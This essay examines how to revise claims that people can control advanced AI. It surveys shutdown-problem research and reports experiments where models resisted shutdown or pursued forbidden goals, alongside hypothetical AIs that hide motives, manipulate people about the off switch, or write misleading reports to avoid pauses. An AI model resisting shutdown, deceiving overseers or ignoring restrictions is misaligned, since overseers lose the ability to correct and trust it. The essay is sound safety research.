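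So the dispute is largely about whether an AI will hide its motives. If it won't, Carlsmith's many easy-to-run tests are real evidence, and developers can study how its behaviour changes as its opportunities grow. But an AI that hides its motives will keep passing tests of this kind, so running more of them won't reveal those motives.

### Making the step smaller

The forum essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts that everyone faces this gap, including theorists, because their ideas also come from a world without superhuman AI. It proposes making each step small enough that people can recover from a bad one.

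Some of its suggestions would make a result more likely to transfer to more powerful models. Developers could build theories that predict how a new ability will change a model's behaviour, and record how often the predictions come true. It also suggests reducing the difference between one model and the next, by training only models slightly more powerful than the last. Developers could surround these models with defences that limit the damage from a failure.

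How much smaller steps help depends on how risk grows with their size. Suppose one jump of size ten has a 50% chance of disaster. If risk is proportional to size, ten steps of size one each have a 5% chance, or about 40% in total, which is only a little better. If risk grows with the square of the size, each small step has a 0.5% chance, or about 5% in total. The second pattern is plausible if people learn from each step and small surprises are much easier to correct than large ones. It also requires progress to be roughly continuous, which is one of the five assumptions in DeepMind's plan.

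Yudkowsky and Soares make the strong objection that, however small the steps are, one of them takes AI from being unable to win to being able to, and that this step changes the AI's options far more than its abilities. Defenders of small steps can reply that strong defences postpone that step, and that well-aligned AI might be available to help by then. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes an optimistic scenario of this kind, in which developers first create an AI of roughly human ability that they can trust as much as the most trustworthy people alive, and then direct it to solve the remaining problems.

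Experts draw very different conclusions from the tests so far. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the evidence hasn't ruled out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. They can both be right about today's models, which mostly can't take over and so haven't been tested in the situation the two disagree about.

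Under the forum essay's ideal rule, no one could train a new model until they could show that the current one is adequately aligned and that they understand why. The laboratory in the example might meet the first condition with a long run of good test results. If its models were as opaque as today's, it probably couldn't meet the second, and so couldn't start training the successor.

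## Revising the assumption and the concept

Before the press arrives, the engineer learns that the maker has weighed a similar machine at 52 tonnes, so 40 tonnes is less likely than she thought. She also learns that the ground under the east end of the factory is soft, so her calculations hold only for the west end. Finally, she realises that she should have used the force of the press's blows in her calculations rather than its weight at rest.

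People who assume that they could partly control a superhuman AI can revise the assumption in three ways. They can change how probable they think it is, narrow its scope, or change what they mean by "control". Each revision produces a new statement of the assumption, so the three are easy to confuse, but they need different reasons.

The probability assigned to the assumption should change when an observation would be more likely if the assumption were false than if it were true, or the reverse. The assumption's scope should shrink when control fails in one identifiable respect, such as against one kind of disturbance, but holds elsewhere. The definition of control should change when it misclassifies a case. Suppose an AI obeys every order to pause but writes its progress reports so that nobody ever wants to give one. Defining control as mere obedience would wrongly imply that people control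 when this AI pauses.

### How much a failed test should count

Suppose you give the premise that partial control is possible a probability of 0.4, and a safeguard then fails a test. You think the failure had a probability of 0.3 if the premise is true, since a bad safeguard can fail even on a controllable AI, and 0.8 if the premise is false. By Bayes' rule, your new probability is

(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20.

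Now suppose the test used a stand-in only weakly related to a superhuman AI, so that the failure had a probability of 0.5 if the premise is true and 0.6 if it is false. The same calculation gives 0.20 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.36, so the failure hardly changes your estimate that the premise is true.

Doubts about transfer can produce these weaker figures. Suppose the stand-in has a one in five chance of resembling the superhuman AI in the way that matters. If it doesn't, the safeguard fails 55% of the time whether or not the premise is true. The probability of failure is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.50 if the premise is true, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.60 if it is false.

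Repeating the test can't remove the doubt about whether the stand-in is relevant. If so many safeguards fail that you become certain nobody can control the stand-in, the premise is false if the stand-in is relevant, but if it is irrelevant, there was a 55% chance of this result whether or not the premise is true. The result therefore had a probability of 0.44 if the premise is true and 0.64 if it is false, which lowers your probability for the premise to about 0.31. Further tests on the same stand-in can't lower it any more. You would need a better stand-in, or better evidence that this one is relevant.

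The timing of the estimates also matters. A researcher who decides after a failure that it was 80% likely whether or not the premise is true will keep the premise's probability at 0.4, because a result that is equally likely either way is no evidence about the premise. By the same reasoning, a success would have been no evidence either, but few researchers would say so after seeing one.

### Making the claim smaller

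The laboratory whose AI designs its successor's training claims that ten reviewers will catch at least 99% of unapproved changes. Suppose colleagues plant 300 changes in the code and 100 in the training data, and the reviewers catch every change to the code but miss six in the data. The laboratory would then have to limit its claim to changes in the code.

The smaller claim must be at least as probable as the original, because whenever the reviewers control both the code and the data, they control the code. If the laboratory gave the original claim a probability of 0.4 and gives the new one 0.7, the number is higher because the laboratory is claiming less, not because it has received good news. Anyone can reach near certainty this way by retreating to a trivial claim, such as that people will control the colour of the off switch.

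The AI can still slip changes into the data, so the laboratory has to find another safeguard against this. It also has to review every plan that relied on the original claim. If the decision to train the successor assumed that people had checked the data, that decision is now less well supported.

### Replacing a vague concept

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should also have exact rules and be fruitful, by which he meant that people can state many general laws with it. Finally, it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow. In Carnap's example, people used to count whales as fish because they live in the sea, and zoologists replaced this concept of fish with one that excludes whales. The new concept departs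 from ordinary speech, but the animals it covers have much more in common.

The form with five blanks is an explication of "people can control it". It is much more exact than the ordinary phrase but somewhat less simple. Whether it is fruitful depends on what researchers can find out with it.

Carnap's criteria help someone choose between two concepts, but they don't cover how to begin when there is nothing reliable to check a new concept against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied how physicists managed this with temperature. The first people to build thermometers had no thermometer to test them with, so they trusted instruments that agreed with touch in obvious cases, such as boiling water being hotter than ice. The instruments then showed that touch can be wrong. If you hold one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and then put both in lukewarm water, it feels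 warm to the first hand and cool to the second, while a thermometer gives a single reading.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People use a standard they know is imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. They also need some way to tell that they are getting closer. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He compared thermometers of the same type under the same conditions and distrusted any type whose thermometers gave different readings.

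### Corrigibility as a worked case

AI researchers have been revising the concept of corrigibility for more than ten years. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) started from the ordinary idea of an AI that lets people fix it, and they called an AI corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. First, it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. Second, it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Third, it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. Fourth, it preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other AIs.

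They then reduced this to a small problem about a shutdown button. The AI should meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. It builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious design gives the AI one score for its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and another for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose it expects 10 from its work. If shutting down is worth 4, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. It has no reason to interfere only when shutting down is worth exactly what it expects from its work, and that amount keeps changing.

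The philosopher Stuart Armstrong devised a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the shutdown score so that the AI expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI with their version of it shuts down when told to and won't give up anything to change the chance that somebody presses the button. But this AI also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make another AI obey shutdown commands. In the laboratory's case, the AI would leave the off switch out of its successor if including one took an extra minute.

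The AI also has an odd incentive to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The AI plans as if the button will stay unpressed, so it values building the arm at 10 and builds it.

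By Carnap's criteria, this version of corrigibility gained exactness but lost similarity to the ordinary idea, since a button is a crude form of correction. Soares and colleagues knew this. They had no plans to fit AIs with buttons, and they expected the eventual theory to look nothing like theirs. The simplification was still fruitful, because it revealed a conflict that was hard to see in the ordinary idea. An AI that acts exactly as its normal goal requires until somebody presses the button won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient.

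#### An AI that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps the off switch but drops the assumption that the AI knows its goal. The AI is meant to do whatever is good for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers to a person who knows which case it is, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The AI leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information, so nobody has to fine-tune a shutdown score.

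The result depends on how good the person's judgement is. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting only if e is below 0.4. In general, with equal stakes on both sides, the AI should defer only if the person is wrong less often than the AI would be if it acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

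A superhuman AI may see people much as the car sees the toddler. If it is 99% sure that its action is good, it should defer only to someone who gets this kind of decision wrong less than 1% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, an AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. An AI that knows more about what people want therefore tends to have less incentive to leave the switch alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recalls another point from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that if the AI can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

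*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that deference can also fail because of an ordinary programming error. In one game, a cautious action is worth 1 to the person. A bold action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on something about the person's preferences that the AI doesn't know. There is also a one in ten chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the AI score the −50 case as +54. The faulty AI expects the bold action to be worth at least 2 whatever the person prefers. It therefore ignores an order to shut down, because no information in the order could change its choice. This does damage in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most anyone can gain from a game is 2.

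The faulty AI was uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but about the wrong thing. Carey points out that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has gone wrong, including the AI's model of what people want. When Carey hard-wired the AI to obey shutdown orders, the person could get an average of 0.9, but the hard-wiring stopped working once the faulty AI could take a route that avoided the button. Carey wanted a guarantee that depends on one small, verified part of the program and holds even if some of the AI's beliefs about people are wrong.

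*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to repeated ones, in which the AI learns when to ask and the person learns when to check. In one simulation, the person knew nothing about the task and only picked random moves that avoided lava, but the pair still learned to finish the task without touching the lava. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, the AI can't benefit from acting more independently in a way that harms the person. But the designer has to create those conditions, and the person can't override an AI that chooses to act without asking. The game shows how a cooperative AI could learn when to ask, but it doesn't make Carey's faulty AI any safer.

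#### Asking for less

Other researchers dropped some of the five requirements. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, gave up the one that forbids an AI to seek its own shutdown. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which do useful work as a means to that goal. Such an AI would act as a tripwire, because if it became dangerously capable, it might use its new abilities to shut itself down. One objection is that it would manipulate people into pressing the button, but they argue that they can answer this.

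*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps all five requirements but proposes replacing the single reward with separate goals in strict order, so that the AI considers its task only after the safety goals have ruled some actions out. It includes a proof that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements in a broad class of situations where the AI can shut down or tamper with its own reward.

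In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) reduced corrigibility to shutdown alone. Such an AI doesn't have to accept other changes, repair safety measures or pass its obedience on to its successors. By requiring less, Thornley hopes to get an AI that allows shutdown even if its goals are bad, and offers this as a third line of defence behind full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting.

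Thornley proposes training an AI that has no preference between a shorter and a longer life, however good or bad either is, but does have preferences between lives of the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the AI will then act as if it can't affect when people shut it down. Suppose it can leave the shutdown button alone, with a 50% chance of early shutdown, and make 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early or 9 if it comes late. Or it can use resources that would have made one paperclip to cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%, and make 0 paperclips if shutdown comes early or 8 if it comes late.

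An ordinary AI expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's AI ignores the probabilities of the two lengths and adds up the paperclips it would make in each, which gives 10 for leaving the button alone and 8 for resisting. It therefore leaves the button alone, even though it cares only about paperclips.

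Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the training method. Small AI agents collected coins in simple mazes, each of which had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents got less reward if they kept choosing the same length of life. In mazes they hadn't seen before, they scored about 0.75 for usefulness and slightly more for neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent varies the length of its life. A language model that chose between written descriptions of the same kind of situation scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. Choosing from five options is much simpler than running a company's computers, but most rival proposals have been tested even less.

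In these scores, "usefulness" measures only how well an agent does for the length of life it chose. In one maze, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or delay shutdown and reach one worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent does each half the time and collects 3 on average, while an agent that always presses the delay button collects 4, yet both get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but explain that scoring agents this way would reward the preference they want to remove.

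In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this understates how much usefulness the method sacrifices. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would still leave it behind half the time and get a perfect score. Thornley and colleagues reply that the theory predicts agents will also be useful in the ordinary sense when they can't simply choose how long they run, but the maze results don't settle the dispute.

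Thorstad also narrows the problem. The AI would need to accept shutdown only in certain circumstances, above all when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thornley's version forbids the AI from encouraging people to shut it down, but Thorstad's allows this because it might be a good thing for a dangerous AI to do. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't show that this smaller problem is hard. A dog that prefers to eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner asks, and an AI that would rather keep running may still stop when people tell it that it is about to cause a disaster.

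This version fits arguments about extinction better, but it is harder to test. The AI, or the people in charge, would have to recognise which circumstances are catastrophic, and Carey's faulty AI scored the worst outcome as the best. An AI that resists shutdown in harmless situations and allows it in dangerous ones would meet Thorstad's definition, but few laboratories could safely check that it behaves this way.

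#### Whether the concept is improving

Some changes since 2015 are clear gains. Researchers now know that perfect indifference makes an AI careless about its successors, and that uncertainty about people's preferences isn't enough if the AI's model of them is wrong. Anyone proposing a new definition can check it against these cases. But newer definitions haven't replaced older ones the way newer thermometers did, because Thornley's AI and Hadfield-Menell's allow shutdown for unrelated reasons, and Thornley's meets only part of the original idea.

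No existing test of corrigibility would satisfy Regnault either. Thorstad describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted at least 88% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

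*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that most models resisted more when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it appeared in the user's message. Results that vary this much with the instruction's position don't reliably measure a model's tendency to resist. Thorstad concludes that the experiments are weak evidence that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but they are equally weak evidence that it won't.

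The original definition also left open whom the AI should obey besides its programmers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. Designing an AI that is corrigible but not submissive is an unsolved problem. An AI that has to judge who is legitimate could also disobey its principals by claiming that they are not.

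Rost finds something paradoxical in the concept of a corrigible superintelligence, because it would accept limits that it could overcome. It may value accepting them, but then somebody has already solved a large part of alignment. The limits may hold however clever it is, but nobody has shown how to build such limits. Or it may be unable to get round them, in which case it is less capable than a superintelligence is supposed to be. Rost allows that an AI might also conclude that it should accept correction to keep people's trust. A laboratory could hardly rely on this, since the AI could reach the opposite conclusion once their trust stopped being useful.

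### Whether more control is always better

All these definitions treat control over AI as something to increase. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, questions this. He lists several aspects of control: whether a thing follows your wishes, whether you understand it, whether you can monitor it, how precisely you can intervene, and whether you can change or stop it. Your control is complete if you have every aspect in full and keep it in a wide range of circumstances.

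Nyholm thinks the value of complete control depends on what you control. Most people admire self-control, and control over an AI might count as an extension of it if the AI is a tool you use to pursue your own goals. But it is usually wrong to control another person completely. If an AI were a person, or looked and behaved so much like one that it represented a person, keeping control of it might be wrong even though losing control might be unsafe. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, and he suggests avoiding the dilemma by giving them human form only when there is a very good reason.

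Daniela Vacek, another philosopher, replies that nobody should want complete control, because it would be practically impossible over anything as complicated as an advanced AI and would defeat the purpose of having an AI that can work independently. In Vacek's view, considerable control is enough. Vacek adds that considerable control over other people is often acceptable and sometimes a duty, as it is for parents, teachers and employers, provided that it stays within the limits of the role. For example, an employer may check an employee's work but may not choose the employee's religion.

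The premise of partial control avoids the first part of Nyholm's worry because it does not assume complete control. Vacek's second point is useful for setting the premise's limits. Reviewers who can stop a training run look more like employers than like a jealous partner. They look less like employers when they decide what the successor will want, because no employer has that power, although parents have a little of it.

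A moral objection to controlling an AI matters when deciding whether to build it and what to do with it, but does not by itself call for any of the three revisions. If controlling some AI turned out to be wrong, it would be no harder to do, so the probability should stay the same. People also should not redefine control to cover only the acceptable kind, because they would then have no word for the kind they ought to give up.

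### Controllability apart from alignment

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, propose a different change to the concept. They argue that AI safety has concentrated on alignment, which shapes what an AI usually does, and has neglected whether people can make it do something else while it is running. They call an AI system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it with explicit signals, and it stays useful when nobody sends one.

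This definition keeps two of the requirements from 2015, that the AI stops on command and otherwise does its job, but drops the requirement that the AI be willing. If separate software blocks an action regardless of what the AI wants, the system counts as controllable, even though the AI inside it may not be corrigible. The definition therefore covers option control as well as motivation control, and it makes controllability a property of the AI together with the computers and people around it.

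To show that alignment doesn't guarantee controllability, Li and colleagues built a test with 900 tasks. Each gave an AI agent a risky goal, such as gathering information about a company's internal systems, together with an explicit restriction. An agent based on GPT-5.2 kept pursuing the forbidden result in 63% of the tasks. Two sets of added safeguards reduced this only to 58% and 59%. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and then worked on pieces of the forbidden task anyway.

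These results show that the safeguards were poor. The new distinction makes sense, but the results are less convincing as evidence for it. Li and colleagues generated the tasks with methods for tricking models into misbehaving, so an agent could fail just because it went along with a harmful request, and better alignment training might fix that. A cleaner test would give the agent a harmless task and have an authorised person stop it without explaining why. That would separate the two properties, because a well-meaning agent that thought the work too valuable to abandon would fail, and a badly aligned agent on a computer with a working power switch would pass.

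### Keeping a record of the changes

Researchers can make all three revisions honestly if they follow a few rules:

1. Before a test, write down which results would change the probability, which would narrow the claim, and which would show that the definition is wrong.
2. Put a date and a reason on every change.
3. Keep the old wording beside the new one, and judge the same evidence by both.

Here is part of an invented record for the laboratory's 90-day claim. The reviewers were supposed to control when the run started, paused and stopped, and to catch unapproved changes.

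| Day | What happened | Revision | Judged by the old wording | Judged by the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reviewers catch all 300 planted changes to the code but miss 6 of 100 in the data | Scope: the claim now covers code only | Fails | Holds, with the data unprotected |
| 45 | A rival announces a model, and managers shorten two reviews without skipping them | Probability that the claim will hold until day 90: from 0.8 to about 0.6 | Still holds | Wording unchanged |
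| 60 | The AI has obeyed every pause order, but its reports left out the problems that would have prompted more of them | Concept: control over pausing now requires accurate reports as well as obedience | Holds | Fails |

Before the change on day 45, the laboratory had put the probability that managers would shorten reviews at 0.2 if the claim was going to hold and 0.5 if it wasn't. The change on day 60 is easier to trust than most changes of definition, because it makes the laboratory's record worse. It also points to the next measurement, whether the AI's reports match what the computers did.

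Now suppose the laboratory redefines control to fit a failure. In the spring it gives ten pause orders during practice runs, and the computers stop at once in nine of them. In the autumn, with a newer AI, they stop at once in only six of ten. In the other four, the AI first finishes what it is doing, which takes up to an hour. The head of training changes the entry from "the run pauses when the reviewers order it" to "the run pauses at an appropriate point after the reviewers order it", and counts all ten autumn orders as successes. The yearly summary then shows control rising from 90% to 100%, when under the old wording it would have shown a fall to 60%.

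There may be a good reason for the change, since stopping at once might ruin weeks of work. But then the laboratory could set a limit of ten minutes, test the AI against it in new practice runs, and keep the four failures on record. "An appropriate point" turns exactly those failures into successes and doesn't identify any result that would count as a failure. It also lets the AI decide when to stop, which the reviewers were supposed to control.

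Published definitions can be similarly loose, though more openly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an AI as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. It acknowledges that such an AI could resist for a while or improperly influence the decision, and it describes a stricter definition by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt that rules this out. Readers can compare the two definitions and choose, but the laboratory's reviewers can't do the same with the old and new entries if the head of training has deleted the old one. They might order a pause on day 30 and hear from the AI that an appropriate point is coming soon, and the new wording wouldn't let them call this a failure before the run ended on day 90.
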